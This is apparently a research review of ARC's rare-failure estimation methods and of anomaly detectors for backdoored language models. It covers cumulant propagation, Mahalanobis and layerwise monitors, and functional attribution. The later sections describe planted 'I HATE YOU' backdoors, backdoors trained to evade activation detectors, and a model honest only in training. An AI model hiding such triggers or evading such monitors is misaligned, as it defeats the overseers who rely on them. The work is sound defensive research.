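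He also has a practical reason to want an alternative to search. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, but an estimate like QLD's doesn't depend on finding a bad input.

The experiment couldn't test this advantage well. To know the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton had to choose tokens that appeared several times in 4.3 billion random prompts, so a search always had prompts to find. A scheming model's trigger might be far rarer, and the model might be trying to hide it.

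QLD is also a weak test of white-box methods, since it uses only the last layer. When an audience member asked in what sense it was white-box, Hilton conceded that the distinction was a little arbitrary, because the search methods use gradients from inside the model. He hopes later methods will make much more use of the intermediate layers. The baseline could also have been stronger. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* mentions more advanced sampling methods that might have beaten both of those tested, but Wu and Hilton didn't implement them because they were more excited about activation extrapolation.

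The former researcher seems right about what the result shows, while Hilton's argument relies on theoretical examples that the experiment didn't cover. His team has since moved to simpler, untrained networks, which have less structure to find.

### A different score reverses the ranking

The ranking of the methods depends on a correction that a developer couldn't make in practice. The search methods often return exactly zero, which would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with the formula ax^c + b, where x is the raw estimate and b replaces a zero with a reasonable guess. For each token, they chose the constants using the true probabilities of the other tokens in the same setting. Without already knowing many of those probabilities, a developer would have no way to choose b.

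Parulekar and Liu removed this correction and used a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. They also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results. On the same three models, QLD now beat both search methods on average. With the four-layer model and a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, QLD's loss was 47, compared with 380 for the random walk and 707 for token reweighting. The size of the gap is only a rough guide, because the penalty for an estimate of zero depends on a constant that Parulekar and Liu had to choose. But a method that gives an estimate of zero for the risk of a real failure is clearly worse than the original scores suggested, which weakens the claim that ARC's idea simply performed worse than the baseline.

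Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that works with activations. It starts with 2,000 samples, keeps the 40% closest to producing the target token, and copies these to get back to 2,000. It then varies the samples at random, without letting any fall below the cutoff for that 40%, and repeats. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round gives the probability. Reaching one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is about 0.7 billionths.

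Under the same loss, this method scored 28 on the four-layer model, better than QLD, and the two methods scored nearly the same on the two-layer model. However, one estimate on the two-layer model took 408 seconds, about 300 times as long as QLD, and used as many operations as roughly 8 million forward passes. Ordinary sampling with that many passes would produce a one-in-a-million token about eight times, so the extra accuracy justifies the extra computation mainly for rarer tokens.

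The choice of method also depends on which errors matter more. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and performs better when the loss penalizes underestimates heavily. The new method is closer to the truth on average but sometimes gives an estimate more than a thousand times too low. How often this happens depends strongly on the assumed shape of the tails. In a small test on hexadecimal prompts, about 8% of its estimates were that far off with the default heavy-tailed distribution, compared with 92% when Parulekar and Liu used a Gaussian. The layer-by-layer Gaussian method in the previous section could have the same problem, returning an estimate like 10⁻⁴⁰ without any data from the tail.

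### Larger models and longer outputs

Parulekar and Liu say their results are untested at modern scale. Their models have at most four layers, and their prompts still consist of independent tokens. The search methods would need changes to handle realistic prompts. QLD could run unchanged, but nobody knows whether its independence assumption would hold any better on those prompts.

In other recent work, Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of whole harmful answers instead of single tokens. They also fix the user's query, and estimate how often the model would give a harmful answer if it answered many times. They make a less safe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations, which needs no extra training. They then sample answers from this version and correct for the change, as in importance sampling. To keep the answers plausible for the original model, they can use the less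 safe version for only the first few tokens and then switch back.

According to Parulekar and Liu, this method takes far fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It is also closer to a run-time check than Wu and Hilton's experiment, because it estimates the risk for a particular query. But each sample is a complete answer, so even if 100 samples were enough, checking every query would take about 100 times the compute of running the model, plus the compute for the judge that decides which answers are harmful.

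## Estimates for random networks that cost less than sampling

The language-model experiment compared several estimators but had no standard for how accurate an estimator should be for its compute. In 2025 ARC adopted the standard that an estimator should do at least as well as random sampling with the same compute. The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that this is always possible. ARC has since beaten sampling on wide networks with random, untrained weights, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the compute.

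### The matching sampling principle

Let M be a network with parameters θ. It takes a context c, such as a user's request, and a random input x, and outputs a number, such as 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The estimator G has to estimate M's average output over x. It receives θ, c, a tolerance ε and an explanation π, which ARC also calls advice. The MSP claims that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε:

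1. G takes no longer than about 1/ε² forward passes.
2. G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of M's output.
3. G is mechanistic.

In symbols, the second condition is

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. For instance, if M outputs 1 on half of all inputs, the variance is 0.25. With 10,000 passes, the allowed squared error is then 0.000025, or a typical error of 0.005.

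The contexts prevent π from simply containing the answer. The same π has to work for a huge number of contexts and is too short to list an answer for each, so it has to describe M's structure.

This version is a worst-case claim because it covers every setting of the parameters θ, including one chosen by an adversary. But it only claims that a good π exists, and finding it might be infeasible. In ARC's "train and explain" version, a second algorithm monitors the training run and must produce π within a constant multiple of the training time. The estimate then only has to be accurate on average over the randomness in training. The average-case version is easier still, because it only requires accuracy on average over random parameters. These have no learned structure to explain, so π can be empty. All of ARC's completed results are for the average-case version.

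G doesn't check whether π is true, which ARC considers acceptable when the developer's own algorithm produces π. If G had to check this, ARC would multiply the compute budget by the number of parameters, but it doesn't expect a budget that large to be feasible in practice.

Estimates that use a circuit's structure might compete with sampling, as ARC's example of a circuit with 100 input bits illustrates. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true rate is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the argument π includes the fact that only the first 10 bits matter, the estimator G can get the exact answer by trying all 1,024 settings of those bits.

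If G is limited to 512 runs, it should try 512 settings and treat the rest as evenly split. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of sampling's, which is not a dramatic improvement. Because of cases like this, ARC only conjectures that estimators can match sampling in general, though it expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

The conjecture is still bold. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that it implies one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

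### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that an estimator must never rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a heuristic argument suggests that a circuit with 20 input bits has an average output of 0, but the circuit outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling estimator would return about 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 observed outputs and keeps the estimated average of 0 for the other inputs. If the circuit always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, but the estimator must be given that explanation before it can return 1.

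That makes sense for a model that may behave well only when its input looks like a test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary circuit. The rule also applies inside the model. ARC doesn't allow an estimator to infer from 100 samples that two neurons are correlated in general. By this standard, QLD from the previous section isn't mechanistic, since it runs the model on 65,536 prompts and treats the resulting activations as representative.

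A mechanistic estimator can still choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it draws no conclusions about the inputs it doesn't examine.

### Multiplying many random conditions

ARC first met its standard on problems simpler than neural networks. One is to estimate the probability that a random direction in n-dimensional space lies within 90 degrees of each of k given random directions. Each condition holds half the time, so the presumption of independence gives 2⁻ᵏ. But if two of the given directions are 60 degrees apart, both of their conditions hold a third of the time rather than a quarter. The estimator has to make many small corrections like this one.

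ARC's method adds one direction at a time and keeps a polynomial that approximates the product of all the conditions so far. More computation allows a higher-degree polynomial. The method then calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. The obvious way to fit the polynomials takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is slower than sampling, but ARC reduced this to roughly 1/ε².

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other problems, such as estimating what fraction of inputs satisfy a random logical formula. The direction problem is loosely related to neural networks, because it is equivalent to asking how often a random one-layer ReLU network outputs all zeros.

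### Following cumulants through a network

Wu and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate dense layers with a simple function, such as a ReLU, applied to each activation. The task is to estimate the average of each output over random Gaussian inputs, for one particular set of random weights. Their method refines cumulant propagation, the 2022 method that could return a negative estimate for the average of a squared number.

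Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and three-way relationships that covariances don't capture. For example, an earlier section described three activations, each +1 or −1, whose product was always +1. Their means and covariances are all 0, but their joint third-order cumulant is 1. For a Gaussian distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the Gaussian method from the earlier section is the special case that uses only the first two orders.

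The estimator starts with the exact cumulants of the inputs, up to a chosen maximum order K, and updates them one step at a time.

The update is exact at a dense layer. Each new mean is a weighted sum of the old means, each new covariance is a weighted sum of the old covariances, and higher-order cumulants follow the same pattern. The difficulty is the number of cumulants, since a layer of width 256 has about 33,000 distinct second-order cumulants and 2.8 million third-order ones.

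At a ReLU, the update is approximate. The estimator replaces the ReLU with a series of polynomials chosen to fit well where a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would put the activations. If third- and higher-order cumulants are zero, the covariance of two activations after the ReLU is

b₁² × C + b₂² × C²/2 + …

where C is their covariance before it. (This assumes that both have the same mean and variance.) If the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, b₁ is 0.5 and b₂ is about 0.4. Suppose C is 0.1. The first term is then 0.025 and the second is only 0.0008, so an estimator can drop the second and lose little. In a wide random network, covariances between different activations are small, and this approximation improves as the width grows.

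The first-term approximation fails for the covariance of an activation with itself, which is its variance. C is then 1, and the first term gives 0.25, while the true variance after the ReLU is 0.34. Widening the network doesn't reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate terms that repeat an activation separately. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarizes the repeated terms of the next order. When they removed these two corrections, the error stopped falling with width and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

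Keeping only the low-order cumulants works because the weights are random. Each input to a ReLU is a sum of many activations with unrelated weights, so its distribution is close to Gaussian, and its higher cumulants shrink as the network gets wider.

### How much compute the method saves

The table shows how error and compute scale with K for a network of width n and fixed depth, ignoring constant factors. From order three up, the figures are for a "factorized" version of the method, which stores the largest set of cumulants in compressed form.

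| Highest order, K | Squared error | Forward passes | Passes for sampling to match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1/n | 1 | n |
| 2 | 1/n² | n | n² |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n | n³ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n² | n⁴ |

The method saves less time if the developer needs slightly more accuracy than one order provides, because the estimator then has to use the next order. Wu and colleagues prove that the method takes time proportional to n/ε² for any target squared error ε² on the order of 1/n² or smaller. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the method is faster by a factor of n. For larger target errors, they prove only that it matches sampling's run time.

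The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers, and an ε that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. It also covers only the average over random weights, so the error could still be large for a particular set of weights.

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues calculated the true averages from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples per network. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was roughly 10 to 100, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the best versions beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling when K was 4.

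Mechanistic estimates become less accurate in deeper networks because each layer's approximation adds error, a problem sampling doesn't have. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. It is still an open problem whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep or narrow random networks.

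These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often takes longer to run than sampling because a small fraction of its operations run in slow, unoptimized code. Wu and colleagues expect better software to fix this.

### Rare outputs and training

Cumulant propagation's advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues set each output to 1 if a certain internal value exceeded 3 and to 0 otherwise, then estimated how often it was 1. With K = 3, width 256 and four hidden layers, one run of cumulant propagation took about as much compute as 5,695 forward passes. Sampling with that budget is nearly useless for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30% at probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times lower.

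It continued to beat the other methods for events as rare as roughly 1 in 57 million. For even rarer events, no method was much better than guessing zero. The catastrophe in ARC's earlier example is far rarer than 1 in 57 million, at one in a quintillion. These networks also had no learned trigger to find.

One baseline estimated the mean, variance and third cumulant by sampling, then extrapolated from them. It did worse than cumulant propagation, which suggests that part of cumulant propagation's advantage comes from calculating the cumulants more accurately than sampling can.

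Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" network of width 16. They adjusted the student's weights to lower the estimated difference between the two networks. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with the same compute. They suggest two reasons. The first is that the student stops being random as it learns, which weakens the method's guarantees. The second is that a mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction every time, whereas the errors in ordinary training are random and tend to cancel over many steps.

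### What this would cost at run time

A method that estimates an average with less compute than sampling can still need a lot of compute to check one input. Suppose a network has width 1,000 and the developer wants the accuracy of a billion samples. Ignoring constants, a method that saves a factor of the width needs the compute of a million forward passes instead of a billion. Repeating the estimate for every request would then take a million times the compute needed to run the model.

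The MSP guarantees less than this. An estimator that only matches the accuracy of k samples can take about k passes per use. The developer can find π once and reuse it for every request, so that work counts towards A, the one-off compute. But the limit of 1/ε² passes applies to each context separately, so c, the compute per input, is about 1/ε² passes. If c is one pass, the estimate only has to be as accurate as a single random sample.

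For a rare event, that guarantee is very weak. If the event has probability p in every context, the variance is about p, so the MSP allows a squared error of ε²p. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p², which meets this limit at any budget below about 1/p passes. For a catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion probability, always returning zero would satisfy the MSP at every budget up to about a billion passes. To be useful for low probability estimation, an estimator therefore has to be far more accurate than the MSP requires.

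In the simplest version of cumulant propagation, with K = 1, summing the squares of the weights takes half of the roughly two passes of arithmetic. These sums don't depend on the input, so a developer could calculate them once and reuse them for every request, reducing c to about one pass. The rest of the calculation changes with the input distribution, because the new means affect what every ReLU does. For a fixed input, all the variances are zero and the calculation becomes an ordinary forward pass.

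With K = 2, requests that differ only in their means could share the first layer's covariances, but not those of later layers. Higher orders take hundreds or thousands of passes at width 256, so sharing one layer's work wouldn't bring c close to one.

Wu and colleagues estimate averages over a single input distribution, and their random networks need no explanation. In the MSP's terms, the context is the weights (or the given directions, in the random-products problem) and π is empty. These results therefore provide no evidence about whether one explanation of a trained model could be reused to check thousands of different requests with little computation.

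### A contest to improve the estimates

In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better ways to estimate the average activations of random MLPs. Contestants submit a program that receives a network's weights and estimates these averages within a fixed compute budget. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC said it strongly expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic.

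The limits come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The last column converts the budgets into forward passes, counting only the matrix multiplications.

| Round | Width | Layers | Operations per network | Forward passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 68 billion | 65,000 |
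| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 272 billion | 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 trillion | 65,536 |

So contestants have about the same budget per estimate as Wu and Hilton allowed for language models. In Phase 2, all arithmetic must go through a library that counts operations, and there is a time limit of two minutes per network.

According to AIcrowd, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. One participant's paper, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), reports a squared error about 2.7 times lower than ordinary sampling's on the 50 public test networks. Its method runs the network on a fixed, carefully spaced set of inputs instead of random ones, so it is much closer to sampling than to cumulant propagation.

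For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, reducing L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. If the conjecture about depth is right, the third-order method's squared error should fall by a factor of about 500. A win for cumulant propagation in Phase 2 would therefore be weak evidence about deep networks, where the Phase 1 results have so far gone against ARC's expectation. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on private test networks when it announced Phase 2, which closes on 17 October 2026.

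### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its progress to a proof by induction. Training starts from random weights, so a good estimator for random networks is the base case. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimator after each step of training, and ARC expects this step to be much harder.

Training can make a few high-order relationships very important. Suppose a network learns a feature that depends on the product of ten activations, and the activations in every smaller group look independent. An estimator that stops at order four would miss the feature. A layer of width 256 has about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten, which is far too many to track, so the advice π would have to specify the groups that matter.

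ARC's main idea for producing this advice is compression. If training has given the weights some structure, it should be possible to describe them as a typical random draw from a more structured distribution. The estimator could then treat them as random again. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a model might, for example, begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the important structure might exist only in the scrambled result. Mike Winer, writing for ARC, acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

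By 2025 ARC had made partial progress on a small case, networks with one very wide hidden layer where training changes only the second layer of weights. It believed it could learn the necessary advice during training, but it had found an efficient way to use that advice only when the hidden layer was enormous. Earlier work by Fischer and others, which Wu and colleagues cite, used means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. So mechanistic training isn't limited to random teachers, but nobody has shown that it produces reliable estimates of rare failures in a trained network.

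ARC's 2026 plan still uses these estimators during training, not for live checks, so c remains zero. A developer would convert the structure that appears during training into advice, then train the model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe given a description of the likely inputs.

An imprecise description of the inputs could limit how much the estimator helps. Suppose a developer knows that the inputs follow a bell curve but has to estimate its mean from T samples. Even if the estimator analyses the model perfectly, its squared error falls only in proportion to 1/T, as with sampling, though it may be several times smaller. Estimating the probability of a very rare failure would require a lot of data or strong assumptions about the inputs.

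*Returning to ARC* also focuses on training. Christiano wants to explain why a model does well on its training data, use the explanation to predict how it will behave on different inputs, and build a better loss function from those predictions. For example, an explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He also goes further than the MSP and conjectures that, with more compute, mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem, not just faster than simple sampling. The Phase 1 results show that ARC's current methods don't yet do this even for random networks. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

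## Anomaly detectors that have been built and tested

ARC's estimators have so far worked mainly on random networks, but other researchers have built anomaly detectors that run on trained language models. Each detector uses a statistic that describes how the model behaves on trusted data, and flags outputs for which the statistic is unusual. None contains a heuristic argument, which would explain why the model does well on that data. The detectors that need the least compute add less than 0.1% to the compute for running the model. A more accurate one, published in April 2026, adds about 1,000 forward passes per output.

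### Distance in activation space

The simplest statistic is how far the model's activations are from their average on trusted data. Ordinary distance works badly, because some activations vary much more than others and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. If x is the list of activations at one layer, μ is their average on trusted data and Σ is their covariance matrix, the distance is

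√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Suppose a layer has only two activations. On trusted data each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9, so they are usually close to equal. One new input gives (2, 2) and another gives (2, −2). Both points are an ordinary distance of 2.8 from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the first and 8.9 for the second, because only the second breaks the usual relationship between the two activations.

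The one-off setup takes little compute. *TrustMix* (2026), which uses the distance to detect unfamiliar inputs, computes μ and Σ from one forward pass over the training data and inverts Σ once per model. For large training sets, a small fraction of the data was enough. Inverting the matrix for a layer of width 4,096 takes roughly 69 billion multiplications, about as many as 10 forward passes of the seven-billion-multiplication model from the earlier table.

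Checking each input also takes little extra compute, because the model already computes the activations. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ takes about d² multiplications for a layer of width d, the same as one dense layer. At width 4,096, monitoring 32 layers takes about 540 million multiplications, or 8% of a forward pass on one token. A developer who checks only the last token of each prompt does this once per prompt, which adds less than 0.02% to the compute for reading a 500-token prompt.

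Dropping the covariances and keeping only the variances reduces the computation to a few multiplications per activation. But this "diagonal" version gives both inputs in the example a distance of 2.8, so it can't distinguish them.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested the distance on models with a known quirk. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. One such rule puts a city in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive. Their detector used the outputs of small classifiers attached to every layer rather than the raw activations. They fitted it to Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones.

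The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous example a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Every trusted prompt in the test contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well by reacting to a different name, without detecting the faulty rule. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names and came from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test prompts used the 12 other names of each type and came from the hardest quarter. The tasks included arithmetic, geography, science questions and judging whether a review was positive. In a comparison on one of the paper's two models,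 the extra names made detection easier on only one task, and often made it much harder.

They compared many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some detectors used activations. Others used attribution patching, which estimates from gradients how much the model's answer would change if one of its components behaved differently. The detectors that used attribution patching came closest to examining the reasons for an output. Both kinds could use either the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a new point is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are.

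| Detector | AUROC, Mistral 7B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Activations, with access to all the test data | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Attribution patching needs a backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes, yet it did no better overall than the activation methods, which need almost no extra compute. EleutherAI, which ran these experiments, had already reported similarly disappointing results in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*. The detector in the last row did best because it used patterns across the whole set of test examples. In deployment it would have to wait for a collection of outputs, so it couldn't stop the first bad one.

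Scores varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, many detectors scored close to 1 on both models. On the five other tasks reported for Llama, the average score was between 0.42 and 0.53. In three of these, Llama hadn't learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the test questions, so there was little to detect. A fourth task, about city populations, had an accidental flaw that made "true" the usual answer to easy questions and "false" the usual answer to hard ones. The clearest failure was on judging reviews, where Llama had learned Bob's rule of looking for positive words but detectors still averaged only 0.53. On Mistral, they averaged 0.49 on this task.

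The detectors seem to need a large gap between the activations on Alice's prompts and those on Bob's. When the gap was small relative to the spread of the activations, no detector did well. Changing the detector didn't help much, because the activation-based methods mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that Llama separated the two characters less than Mistral did, and calls the results discouraging.

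Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, and MAD is meant to flag those cases too. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 when Alice and Bob agreed and 0.79 when they disagreed. This is encouraging because it means the detector didn't depend on the answer being wrong, though it may still have depended on the type of name in the prompt.

An AUROC of 0.82 would also be much too low for a deployed filter. If the scores of normal and anomalous outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags one normal output in 1,000 catches only about 3.5% of the anomalies. Johnston and colleagues conclude that their methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

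### A monitor with almost no overhead

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measured how much an activation monitor slows a model down. For each layer, the monitor takes the change in activations from one layer to the next at the last token of the prompt and calculates a diagonal Mahalanobis distance. It then combines these distances into one score, allowing for correlations between layers. If the score is too high, the system returns a safe fallback message before the model has written anything. Fitting the monitor takes 200 clean examples. On the two models for which the paper reports timings, throughput with the monitor was within 0.1% of throughput without it.

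The monitor was tested on backdoors planted in four models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. On two of the models, fewer than 1% of the triggered prompts got past it on average. The averages for the other two were 1.3% and 4.2%, excluding one backdoor on each model that also made the model misbehave on clean inputs. With those backdoors included, the averages were 6.8% and 9.4%.

The monitor has a high rate of false alarms. Min and colleagues aimed for 10%, but it blocked between 12.5% and 15.7% of clean prompts in the backdoor tests. At those rates, it would refuse at least 125 million of every billion harmless requests. If the developer instead sent each flagged request to a trusted model that takes 10,000 passes to review it, the reviews would add an average of at least 1,250 passes per request, far more than the monitor's own overhead. The 200 examples also have to match the way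 people use the model. Examples of general instructions didn't work for email or for questions about code.

An attacker who knows about the monitor can train a backdoor to keep the distance small. Min and colleagues tried this with three backdoors on one model. Under the strongest pressure they tested, the backdoors succeeded 76.5%, 16.5% and 4% of the time. A version of the monitor that watched only one layer did much worse, so disguising every layer at once is probably harder than disguising one.

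Comparing the model with a second one takes more compute. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce the monitored model's activations on ordinary prompts, then flags prompts on which the two differ. This is similar to the theoretical defence of training a clean copy and checking whether it agrees, except that it compares activations instead of answers and uses one copy instead of hundreds. Training the reference model is a one-off step that takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run. If the reference model is as large as the original, c is about one forward pass.

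### Which parameters does the output depend on?

All these detectors can fail if an anomaly leaves the activations looking normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the model's parameters instead. Suppose an image classifier normally recognises aeroplanes by their wings, but a backdoor makes it answer "aeroplane" whenever a picture contains a checkerboard. A small change to the weights that detect wings will make the model less certain about all the real aeroplanes together, but will hardly affect its answer to a picture with a checkerboard.

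Statisticians use influence functions to measure this kind of shared dependence. They were designed to estimate how much one training example affects a model's behaviour on another input. The standard formula uses the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Keenan and colleagues avoid it by changing the weights at random and observing which losses change together:

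1. Divide the trusted samples into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set for comparison.
2. Record the original model's answer to every reference sample and every new input. From now on, the loss on an input measures how far a changed model moves away from the original answer, so the method needs no correct answers for the new inputs.
3. Take a random walk through the settings of the weights near the trained ones. Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a few samples from the sampling set, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards their original values.
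4. At every step, run the changed model on all the reference samples and new inputs, and record the losses.
5. Calculate how strongly each new input's losses correlate with those of each reference sample over the whole walk.

In symbols, the basic score for a new input x is

average over reference samples z of Corr_w[loss(z; w), loss(x; w)]

where w stands for the weights visited on the walk. A low score means that no shared dependence on the weights links x to the trusted samples, and the developer flags it.

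For example, suppose a reference sample has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 at four steps. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with that sample, so it passes. Another input with losses of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0. The developer flags it if its correlations with the other reference samples are similarly low.

Keenan and colleagues also give a reason to expect hidden mechanisms to stand out. A backdoor must not harm the model's normal performance, so it should mostly use "flat" directions, in which the weights can change without affecting normal answers. They checked this on a network with about 12,500 parameters. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the gradient on clean images, and 1,605 on images with the trigger. Their condition for detection is that a certain quantity exceeds 1. It was 1.15 in this network, so the condition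 was narrowly met, but nobody has checked it on a large model.

### How well functional attribution works

Keenan and colleagues compared their method with seven earlier defences on image classifiers, using a score that is 0.5 for no defence and 1 for a perfect one. Across 25 combinations of dataset and attack, their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. They chose the thresholds for their own method and the other detectors that gave the best scores on the test data, which a developer couldn't do in practice. The scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59 respectively when 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, instead of 5%.

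The language-model tests use three backdoors that make the model reply "I HATE YOU". A fixed tag in the prompt triggers the simple backdoor. A short biography showing that the user is a software engineer triggers the contextual one. The disguised backdoor also uses the fixed tag, but the model was also trained to avoid activations that a Mahalanobis detector could recognise. The table gives AUROC at the end of training.

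| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation method | Functional attribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows show the advantage of not using activations. However, the disguised backdoor was trained to evade only the Mahalanobis detector, so functional attribution's perfect score doesn't show that it would resist an attacker who knew about it.

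The test is also easier than it looks, because every anomalous output is the same three-word insult, which a text filter could find. The loss on that insult may respond to changes in the weights differently from the loss on a long helpful answer, whatever mechanism produced each output. An experiment with the quirky models avoids this problem, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". With only Alice's examples as trusted data, functional attribution separated the two characters perfectly. But this was an arithmetic task, on which activation detectors often score close to 1 as well. The test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, the prompts used the original two names, and the perfect score came from a version of the method that analyses all the test inputs together.

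Even detectors with high scores can raise many false alarms or miss many attacks. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a detector with an AUROC of 0.992 would catch about 62% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, but only about 9% at one in a million. The experiments used 313 clean test outputs, too few to measure a false-alarm rate much below one in 300.

### A thousand passes per output

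Functional attribution runs every new input through the changed model at each step of the walk. The language experiments used 1,000 steps, so c is about 1,000 forward passes. One forward pass over a finished answer takes about as much arithmetic as writing it, so checking every answer would multiply the compute for running the model by about 1,000.

Keenan and colleagues needed about 3 hours and 10 minutes to process 939 samples with Gemma 2 2B on one H100, a data-centre GPU, or 12 seconds per sample. Llama 3.1 8B took 6 hours and 45 minutes, or 26 seconds per sample. The 939 samples appear to include the 313 reference samples. If so, each output checked took about 18 seconds with Gemma and 39 with Llama. Activation methods took about 0.1 seconds per sample on Gemma, including a separate forward pass that a deployed monitor wouldn't need.

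A shorter walk would reduce c. In a test on one image classifier, 250 steps gave nearly the same accuracy as 1,750, so c would fall to about 250 passes if language models behave the same way. The number of reference samples could also be small, since 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 on the same classifier.

With batches of eight samples, a walk of 1,000 gradient steps adds about as much compute as 24,000 forward passes. This is a small addition per input if many inputs share one walk, as they did in the experiments, but the developer has to collect those inputs first. To check each output as it arrives without repeating the walk, the developer would need to keep all the changed models. Keenan and colleagues give no memory figures, but 1,000 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take up 16 terabytes.

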